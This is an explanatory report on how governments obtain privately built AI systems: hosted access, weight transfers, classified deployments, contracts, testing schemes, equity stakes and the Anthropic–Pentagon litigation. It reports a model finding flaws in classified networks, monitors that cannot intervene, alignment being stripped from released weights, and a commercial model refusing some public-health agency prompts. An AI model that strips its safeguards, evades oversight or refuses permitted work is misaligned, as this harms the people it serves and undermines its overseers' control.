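# Handing a privately built AI system to the state: the routes, the developers' legal exposure and the oversight of unauthorised projects

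## What is handed over, by whom and to whom

Private companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, so a government that wants to use such a model, test it or keep it from others has to deal with its owner. A handover is any arrangement by which a state agency gains use, possession or command of a privately built AI system. It can range from a website login to the seizure of a company. The most important owners are the frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest level of capability. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports, from records that the news site The Intercept sued to obtain, that four of these developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, already work closely with the US military.

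In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) call the present arrangement "Light-Touch", in which companies develop AI and the government regulates them lightly. They doubt it can last, because they expect governments to step in as AI becomes more important militarily and economically. Their opposite extreme is a "US National Project", in which the US government races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide.

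In June 2026, a US official told the Associated Press that Mythos, then Anthropic's most capable model, had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems within hours during a test. *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (The Next Web, 2026) stresses that the official did not claim the model had exploited them. *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems* (Tom's Hardware) relays a stronger claim from The Economist, which quoted Senator Mark Warner as saying that the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) had told him the model broke into almost all of the classified systems in hours. This account is indirect, and no public evidence confirms it. But the more cautious claim is enough to explain the state's interest, because a private company held a tool that could find weak points in the US government's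 most closely guarded networks.

### The layers of a system

A trained model is a set of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model without the developer. The developer's operation also includes the software that serves the model to users, the filters that monitor or block requests, the training code and data, the computers, and the staff who know how these parts fit together. A state can obtain some of these without the rest, and what the developer gives up depends on which ones the state obtains.

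The most limited form of handover is access over a network. The model stays on computers that the developer runs or rents, and the agency sends requests and receives answers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a hosting developer can still do: monitor usage, limit its rate, investigate abuse, update safeguards, revoke access, or discontinue the model. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the customer controls the prompt, the context and any guardrails placed around the request, but not the weights, the training data, the updates or what the provider logs.

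On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its frontier models. Anthropic responded by disabling Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5 for all users, TechCentral reports in *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. An agency that depends on a hosted model has reason to fear a private company's power to revoke access, but a government that wants a dangerous model contained has reason to welcome it.

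The best-documented example of a copy on a government network is Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security users. The Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) has used it through partner companies' platforms since March 2025. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic can see and do little there. A monitor records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. A usage policy forbids certain uses, but the court calls it "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot directly see what the department does with the model.

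The government had earlier justified its measures against Anthropic by asserting that the company kept backdoor access to its deployed models. Anthropic denied this to an appeals court in April, in a filing that the Associated Press, in *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026), describes, and by August the government had backed away from the claim. The court treats the absence of any such access as undisputed, which makes it unusually solid evidence in a bitter lawsuit. (The lawsuit itself remains open on another front. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the government on 25 September in a parallel case under a different statute, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, records.)

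The developer's training is one form of influence that stays with the copy after delivery. A usage restriction can be a contract term, or it can be a trained-in refusal, where the model tends to turn down certain requests. A trained-in refusal works even on a closed network where nobody from the company is watching, and it lasts until somebody retrains the model.

A recipient that holds the weights and is free to alter them can adapt the model to a new purpose, remove its safety mechanisms, build it into an autonomous agent or pass it on. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that none of this needs the developer's cooperation or even its knowledge. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that once weights are public, the provider's usage policy is "a document, not a control", and that outsiders can remove the model's alignment with an afternoon of further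 training. Both works have public release in mind. A developer that gives weights to a single agency at least knows whom to sue, but it has no more technical control over the model than it would after a public release. Legal rights against holders of weights also have a poor record. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's downloadable models, which Meta's licence expressly prohibited.

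The attraction for a state is this loss of developer control. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that a government holding the weights no longer depends on a vendor's policy, finances or supply of security-cleared staff. The preprint is polemical and overstates the independence that weights alone confer. By Grogan's own account, models grow stale because their training data stop at a certain date, and much of what users experience as capability comes from work done after the main training run.

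To retrain the model or build a successor, the agency needs the training code and data. The developer then loses its head start over anyone with whom the agency shares them. Barnett and Scher list protecting such "algorithmic secrets" as a separate research problem from protecting weights, which is sensible because a thief or a ministry might get one without the other.

Unlike the other things a developer can hand over, computers and staff cannot be copied. A developer that delivers weights keeps its own copy and can go on selling the model. A developer whose data centre works for the state loses that capacity for as long as the arrangement lasts. The capacity is scarce: frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, and running the finished model for large numbers of users is a continuing cost. An agency can hire staff or contract for their time, but they can resign. Vetting also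 delays secret work, and Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months. Nationalisation means taking ownership or full command of a company or its assets. A state that commands the weights, code, computers and staff has done this, whatever it calls the arrangement. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, would also apply the word to equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and the state's allocation of computing power. That usage blurs a useful distinction, because a five per cent stake does not let a government run the model.

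### The recipients

"The government", like "the system", can mean several different things. Civilian agencies mostly want what other large offices want. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available for government work through a version of ChatGPT that had passed FedRAMP, the federal approval scheme for cloud services. The ordinary commercial product can still be a poor fit for these agencies. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic then worked with its partners to adjust the service.

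The military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to records from The Intercept's lawsuit cited in Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its defence contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The two documents are compatible, because a contract can forbid uses that the model would not refuse. Preventing those uses then depends on the customer keeping its word.

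Intelligence services have a particular interest in models that can break into networks, since that is part of their job. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, reports that a top official said in August that the NSA wants access to "all" AI models, and that the agency has taken a key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing them. Under the executive order behind that programme, developers may offer certain frontier models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners.

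A testing institute, by contrast, needs a model only long enough to measure it. The obvious American candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department, which OpenAI has named as a possible home for federal testing. The choice of tester changes what the developer is handing over, because the NSA has an operational use for a newly discovered way into a network and a standards body does not. A test at the NSA may therefore also serve as a demonstration for a future user.

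Legislatures can be both customers for AI systems and investigators of them. Under an August 2025 agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, Anthropic offered Claude Gov to all three branches of government, including Congress and the courts. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress, found that the guardrails on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had not stopped its staff from developing detailed plans for attacks (Dille, 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*).

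Home governments worry most about AI systems being handed to foreign states, but much of this supply is open and goes to friendly countries. OpenAI lists cyber defence partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Germany and the European Union's cybersecurity agency. It also supplies NATO's communications agency, which uses up to 300 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) a month, according to a company statement that UA.News reports in *OpenAI gives NATO access to AI models for cyber defense*, citing the Anadolu Agency.

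### Three holders of the same model

Suppose a model can break into most computer networks, which is more than anyone has confirmed Mythos can do. Three hypothetical holders of this model would be in very different positions.

The open company is a registered developer. Its board knows about the model, and the company reports it to the authorities as the law requires. The company owns the weights and the code, employs the staff and has the computers, so it can bargain with an agency, offering any layer of the system and withholding the others.

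In the concealed project, a team inside a company hides its model from the board and the authorities. The team may have the weights on a disk and full access to the company's data centre, but the company ordinarily owns what its employees build there. If the team approaches an agency, it is therefore usually offering its employer's property without the employer's knowledge.

The independent group is a few people who hold an equally capable model but have no company, government contract or official contact. They are unlikely to have trained it from scratch, because that takes so many chips. More plausibly, they started from weights that a developer had published or from a stolen copy. Published weights are a realistic source, since Barnett and Scher expect highly capable models to be openly released if present trends continue. The group can offer little beyond the weights and its own knowledge.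 It also can't easily prove that it has kept no copy. Any holder of weights has that difficulty, but a registered company has premises that officials can inspect and a business it could lose.

### Legality and legitimacy

Three legal questions need separate answers for each of the three holders: whether the transfer is lawful, whether the project was lawful before it, and whether the recipient is entitled to the power that the model confers. The open company may have filed every report on time and still commit a crime by sending its weights to a foreign service. The independent group may be acting lawfully when it surrenders its model to the proper authority, even if it broke the law to get it. If the concealed team passes its model to a single intelligence officer who tells neither his superiors nor the legislature, a state employee has the model but the state does not control it.

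Entitlement depends on both law and legitimacy. An act is legal if the rules in force permit it. Legitimacy depends on whether those who hold a power have a rightful claim to it and are accountable for its use. Legitimate institutional control therefore means control by bodies that have legal authority over a project, know what it does and can stop or correct it. A project can comply with every existing rule and still lack such control, especially where the technology is newer than the rules. Anthropic made a similar argument in its emails to the Department of Defense, saying that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance of Americans that existing law was not written to address. If that is right, permission for "all lawful uses" includes uses that legislators never considered.

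The government bases its reply on its mandate. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote, in a post quoted by the trade news site MeriTalk, that the president and the department, "not a tech company", hold authority over the military and control its operations. This is a strong argument against the company, since nobody elected its executives, and Kalash thinks the largest AI firms face a legitimacy crisis for much the same reason. But an elected president's authority to command the armed forces does not establish that Congress or the courts would know how the forces use a network-breaking model, or could stop them. Kalash also sees a conflict of interest where the state is a company's shareholder, customer and regulator at once, because a government that profits from a firm may investigate it less aggressively.

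Barnett and Scher judge that private development under light regulation carries a high risk of misuse and a moderate risk of a lasting harmful regime, while a US national project carries a low risk of misuse and a high risk of such a regime. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and both researchers favour an international halt over either course. Still, the shift in risk they describe is plausible, because moving a dangerous model from many private developers to one government makes misuse by outsiders less likely but makes the outcome depend more on whether anyone can check that government.

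## Voluntary routes: sale, licence, testing access and shared ownership

A developer can sell or license its system to the government, lend it for testing, give it away, or bring the state in as a shareholder or partner. In the United States, all of these require an official with actual authority to bind the government. The Supreme Court held in *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947) that anyone who deals with the government bears the risk that an official has exceeded his authority. A general's promise to pay for a model, or to protect its makers from prosecution, may therefore not bind the government. A team that hides its project from its board has a similar problem, because it rarely has the authority to sign for the company.

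### Ordinary purchases and price agreements

In an ordinary purchase, an agency describes what it needs, companies make offers, and a contracting officer signs for the government. *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (Press, 2026) explains that federal law requires "full and open competition" and that rival firms can challenge an agency's choice in court. Agencies generally accept the same licence for commercial software that other customers get, unless its terms conflict with federal law or fail to meet the agency's needs, so a developer's usage restrictions can become part of the contract.

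The government can leave such a contract much more easily than the developer can. Its standard terms allow termination for convenience, which lets the agency stop at any time if it pays for the work already done and some of the costs of stopping. The agency can also terminate for default if the developer fails to perform, which may hurt the developer's chances of winning later contracts. The developer has no equivalent right to leave, and it normally has to keep working while it disputes a decision. Many contracts also let the agency extend the term for several years at prices fixed at the start. The developer's best chance to refuse something is therefore before it signs.

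The General Services Administration also negotiates prices and terms for the whole government, but each agency still places its own order. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to charge one dollar for the first year. This saves taxpayers money at first, but an agency that has reorganised its work around one of these tools will be in a weak position to negotiate when the introductory price ends.

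### Prototype agreements

The Department of Defense can avoid most procurement rules by using an "other transaction", a binding agreement that is legally neither a procurement contract nor a grant. For prototypes, a "nontraditional" defence contractor, roughly a firm that has not recently held a defence contract under the government's full cost-accounting rules, must usually take a significant part in the work. Alternatively, the private parties can pay at least a third of the cost. A new military use of a commercial product legally counts as a prototype, so a chatbot already on sale can qualify. OpenAI received a prototype agreement worth up to $200 million in June 2025.

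The department typically publishes a problem, picks among short proposals and negotiates with the company it prefers. It then pays the company at agreed milestones. If the department chose the company competitively and the prototype succeeds, it can award a production contract without another competition, so a small trial can lead to a large deployment.

Almost everything else is negotiable, including who owns improvements to the model, what the government may inspect and whether the developer can leave. A developer with a scarce product can therefore negotiate usage restrictions or a right to leave that an ordinary contract would not give it. The public loses some protection, because the Government Accountability Office will generally hear only complaints that an agency should not have used this route. Outsiders already struggle to see how the military deals with AI companies. Biddle, for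 example, relied on records from a lawsuit.

### Copies on classified networks

Before a developer's staff can work on a classified network, the company needs a facility clearance, which it can't request for itself. A government agency or a contractor that already has a clearance must sponsor it and show a real need. Investigators then check the company's ownership for foreign influence, and its senior managers need personal clearances. The software needs separate approval from an official, who reviews the security evidence and signs an authorisation to operate, and can later withdraw it. Even unclassified military work can involve a long wait. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the Pentagon spent months on security testing before it approved an OpenAI product for such use.

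In May 2026 the department announced agreements to put AI systems on its classified networks. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Oracle and Reflection. Noury (2026) reports in *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* that the agreements cover "lawful operational use", but could not obtain their financial terms. The Telegraph India's *Pentagon signs deals with top AI firms for classified networks* cites a report that Google's agreement allows "any lawful government purpose".

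Wording of this kind makes the law, rather than the company's policy, the limit on use. Other limits may remain. OpenAI, for example, maintains that its defence contracts still exclude certain uses. But a developer that has agreed to all lawful purposes, with no exclusions, has little ground for objecting later to a use it finds wrong if the government's lawyers consider it legal.

The department can also replace a supplier, though this takes time. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September 2026 the department was preparing to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, following a dispute over usage restrictions.

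The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 5 June, directs the military and the intelligence agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, block, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system their people depend on. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. This also applies to subcontractors, so a developer can't avoid the rule by selling through a partner. An agency head may grant an exception for up to a year but must report it to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

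The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reads this as a duty to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. The timing makes that reading natural, but the text is less clear. A remote off-switch and an unannounced update that makes the model worse both plainly violate the policy. A contract term that forbids mass surveillance gives the developer no technical power to prevent anything, yet an agency could still call the developer's insistence on it an attempt to prevent use. Trained-in refusals are even harder to classify, because the developer builds them in before delivery and the agency may know about them when it accepts the model. A careful developer would get the agency to acknowledge in writing any refusals the developer intends to keep.

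Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes the memorandum as an effort to compel AI companies to comply with administration policy. The memorandum also tells agencies to bring in the most advanced models from several vendors, which strengthens the government's bargaining position because one developer's refusal matters less if agencies have already installed models from two others.

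The memorandum also offers suppliers help with vetting staff, testing their defences and protecting their data centres. It forbids the security agencies to use AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. However, it creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that suspected unlawful surveillance could not sue under it.

### Testing before release

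Developers can let the government test a model without letting it use the model for its own work. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware) reports that five leading developers had agreed by May 2026 to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to models before public release. By then the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased systems. It still had no permanent statutory basis, so a later administration could weaken or close it without Congress's approval.

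The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, sets out a second arrangement. A developer first asks the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using a classified benchmark of the model's ability to attack or defend computer systems. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can then choose those partners together.

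The 30-day period runs up to the model's release to trusted partners, which may come well before its public release, though news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. The order provides for protecting the developer's secrets and intellectual property and for limiting how the government uses the model. Like the memorandum, it gives developers no enforceable rights, so a cautious company would want those protections in a signed agreement.

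The developer can decline all of this. The order rules out any reading of the section that would authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release, although an early draft would have made review compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A later draft set the review period at 90 days. Buntz (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* that Trump was due to sign a near-identical order on 21 May but cancelled after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks told him that a 90-day review would slow American companies in their competition with China.

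How voluntary the programme is in practice depends partly on what happens to a company that refuses, and the public can't check this. The administration finished the detailed framework by its 1 August deadline, but Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. There may be good reasons to keep a benchmark for hacking ability secret, but they don't obviously apply to the procedure for submitting a model or the consequences of declining.

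Another weakness is that the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, as Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has warned that officials could use such powers against companies in conflict with the administration. A company that was not chosen would get a powerful defensive tool later than its competitors.

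*Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) proposed a different voluntary scheme a month before the order. Ball and Frazier doubted that the president had clear legal power to make developers submit models. Under their scheme, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test a model two or three weeks before general release, using publicly disclosed evaluations. If it found a serious threat, the federal cybersecurity agency could help hospitals, local governments and others prepare, drawing on an existing emergency fund. Ball and Frazier expected developers to agree because a cyberattack by a model that had skipped testing would be a disaster for its maker, and because cooperation could head off a compulsory regime. These incentives are strongest for large companies with reputations to protect.

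The United Kingdom relies on similar consent. Its AI Security Institute, part of the government department for science and technology, has no legal power to demand a model. The government has signed memoranda of understanding with developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. These memoranda are published but not legally binding, so either side can stop cooperating. The institute can still do demanding work under them. Ball and Frazier cite its finding that Anthropic's Mythos could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability, a task that would take a person about 20 hours.

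Britain keeps the tester further from the user than the American order does, since a science department runs the British institute while the NSA sets the American threshold. The separation isn't complete, because the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It does not involve handing over any system. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX each promise to monitor their models during training and deployment, including for unintended access to computer systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks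 it again, and an independent board committee receives the results and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord lets the companies choose their own auditors and, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, prescribes no single method of testing. It also lacks a formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), though Trump called it "morally binding". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum control standards in place by 31 January 2027. Outsiders can check whether the companies meet those dates. But the accord gives no agency the right to see a model or an audit, so it does little for a government that wants to know what a developer has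 built.

### Gifts and free services

Giving a system away also involves paperwork, because US agencies can't accept whatever someone offers. The Antideficiency Act bars officials from accepting voluntary services except where another law allows it or in emergencies that threaten life or property. Congress uses funding to control what agencies do. Free labour would weaken that control and could lead to a later demand for payment. Officials therefore distinguish voluntary services from "gratuitous" ones, for which the provider agrees in writing beforehand never to claim payment.

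Gifts of property also need legal authority. The Secretary of Commerce has a general power to accept property that helps the department's work, and the Secretary of Defense can accept money or property for defence programmes. A disk of model weights with a licence to use them looks more like property, while free access to a hosted model looks more like a service. The weights may therefore be easier to give, though they are much more dangerous to hand to the wrong person. The one-dollar agreements avoid most of these questions because they are sales rather than gifts.

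The donor can attach conditions, and the agency can turn the gift down if it dislikes them. Once the agency has accepted the weights, the donor has no contract payments to withhold and may have no practical way to get the weights back. A gift to an official personally, rather than to the agency, can amount to bribery.

### Equity stakes

When the government buys shares in a company, its influence depends on the rights attached to them. The US government's 10 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel came without a seat on the board, but its single "golden share" in U.S. Steel carries a veto over certain major decisions. With an AI developer, a veto over the sale or release of a model would matter far more than a tenth of the profits.

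The Intel deal also shows how hard it can be to tell consent from pressure. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign, then announced days later that Tan had agreed to the stake. A company can legally refuse such a proposal, but its managers have to consider what else the president could do to it.

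In June 2026 Trump said that his team would "look into" giving the public a share in AI companies, and Buntz relays reports that senior officials had already held preliminary talks about buying shares. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 per cent stake. Trump later told Time magazine that he would not nationalise the leading developers but might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TGcom24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*. His administration is divided. When asked about government ownership, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, replied "I hope not", in an interview covered by BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*.

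Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would go much further, imposing a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. He argues that AI draws on humanity's collective knowledge, so humanity should share the wealth. Unlike the stakes that Trump has discussed, this would be compulsory, and it could make the public the largest shareholder in each company. Public control of the models would then depend on the votes attached to the stock and on who cast them.

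Press concludes that the Defense Department's existing equity stakes are probably unlawful on the grounds the department has given so far. The White House asked Congress to include explicit authority to buy equity in the annual defence bill. The department began investing in mid-2025, before Congress had finished the bill, and the version that became law that December did not contain the authority. The department's first justification is that Congress had appropriated money for "investments" to a fund for strengthening defence suppliers. But the December law lists the forms in which the department can pay out that fund, and equity is not among them. The department's other stated justification is the Defense Production Act, which never mentions equity.

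Press does not rule out using other-transaction authority to buy shares, and a defence bill that the Senate has passed would create a clearer but narrower power. Until Congress or a court settles the matter, a developer that sells shares to the Pentagon risks having to unwind the deal. The developer is unlikely to sue, but a competitor might if it loses a Pentagon contract to a company the Pentagon partly owns.

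Even a lawful government stake could drive away a developer's customers. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, predicts that nobody abroad will trust an AI company partly owned by the US government, just as Americans distrust the Chinese firm Huawei. He probably overstates this, since foreign customers already buy from firms with close ties to the Pentagon. But a ministry abroad that holds sensitive data would have one more reason to prefer a domestic supplier.

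### Joint projects

In a joint project, the developer and the state build or adapt a system together. Under the June memorandum, the Department of Energy is to develop AI for national security, partly in partnership with companies, through its Genesis Mission, a programme for AI in science. One established instrument is the cooperative research and development agreement, under which a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and computing but can't pay its partner. The partner may contribute money, people and technology. The parties agree in advance who will own the results and how either can leave.

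A larger arrangement could follow the example of the Energy Department's laboratories. The government owns most of them, including Los Alamos, while private contractors or universities run them and employ the staff. A frontier developer could run a government data centre on similar terms and keep its commercial business separate. But leaving would become harder over time. If government researchers and company engineers have trained a model together on secret data, the company can't take its share of that model when it leaves. A developer that wants to stay free to refuse later work would do better to contribute a finished model than to help train a new one.

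### What the independent group could offer

The independent group's lawful options depend first on where its weights came from. If it modified a published model, the original licence determines whether it can sell or give away the result. If it used a stolen copy, it has no right to sell anything, and its safest course is to surrender the copy through a lawyer to law enforcement or the owner.

If the weights are lawful, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is probably the best first contact, because its job is to evaluate models. The group could offer access for testing without holding a clearance, and could also ask to join the programme under the June order, which is open to "AI developers" of any size. But *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview of its framework. A few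 unknown people would know even less about how to apply or what they were agreeing to.

The group could try to sell the model if its members formed a company and registered as a federal supplier. Because the company would never have held a defence contract, it would count as a nontraditional contractor, which the prototype rules favour. The group could also offer the weights as a gift to the Commerce Department, which could decline them. It could not install a copy on a classified network itself, but a cleared contractor could do so for it, in which case the members might never learn what their model was doing.

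Whichever route it chose, the group would have to prove, without breaking into anyone's computers, that its model works. The June order tells the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, so the group should demonstrate the model on a test network that it owns or has permission to attack. Offering the model to the government doesn't excuse earlier crimes, even if the government accepts. A testing official can't grant immunity, so members who need it should get a written agreement from prosecutors before they hand anything over.

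## When the developer sets conditions: the Anthropic case

A conditional handover lets an agency use an AI system but prohibits some uses that the law would allow. Two American courts have tested one such arrangement, between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, and reached opposite results within a month.

### From contract to exclusion

In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into its work. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the military policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department knew about both restrictions when it cleared the company for Top Secret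 work, and nothing in its records from that period describes them as a security risk.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, made the demand general policy by ordering that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

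Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged emails and draft terms for three months. Amodei wanted the restriction on autonomous weapons because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for them, and a mistake could kill people. He wanted the restriction on surveillance because of the gap he saw in existing law, and because he feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Better models could remove his objection to weapons, but closing the legal gap would probably require new legislation.

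Two incidents made the department more suspicious. Michael later testified that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a restriction. He took this as a demand for a role in approving military operations. Then an Anthropic executive asked a software supplier about Claude's use in a particular operation. Drawing on media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) identifies the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the government has not identified anything the company did to stop it.

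On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable". He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", which lets the department shut a supplier out, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

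The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the department and some others six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The formal determination followed on 3 March and relied on a four-page memorandum by Michael, who called Anthropic a "hostile party". On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days and to write the ban into contractors' agreements.

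### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth used two statutes, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts on 9 March. Congress wrote the first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 because it feared that foreign suppliers could plant malicious code in military systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The two statutes define a supply chain risk in similar terms, but with two important differences.

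| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Northern District of California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
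| Ruling | for Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | for the government, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Effect | designation set aside | exclusion still in force |

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin held that Anthropic was not an adversary within the meaning of section 3252. She read the statute as covering covert acts such as sabotage and hacking, whereas Anthropic had stated its conditions openly. In her view, a supplier does not become a potential enemy of the United States because it "asks probing questions or stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". The government argued that a company this hostile might secretly "poison" a future model. Lin found no evidence for that, and the department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it.

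She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Under the test she applied, a company must first show that its speech was a substantial motive for the punishment, and the government must then prove that it would have done the same anyway. Lin relied largely on the officials' own words to establish motive. In his announcement, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk grew when the company began behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

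The government argued that it would have reached the same decision if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin rejected this for two reasons. The restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone in the department calling them a danger. The government also now feared that Anthropic could secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed, so accepting the department's terms would not have removed the supposed risk.

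The procedure was also poor. Department rules require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael assessed it while he was negotiating with the company. Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters mentioned none. Anthropic had no notice and no chance to reply, which Lin held violated due process. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban on all commercial activity with the company.

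Lin rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that the president's order violated the separation of powers, mainly because the company had barely argued it. She also stressed that the department remains free to choose another supplier. She issued a permanent injunction, according to an analysis for contractors in the National Law Review.

### The Washington ruling

The D.C. Circuit had already hinted at its view in April, when it refused to suspend the exclusion while the case went on. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order, in which all three judges named Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for Hegseth's determination. They weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, and found that the balance favoured the government.

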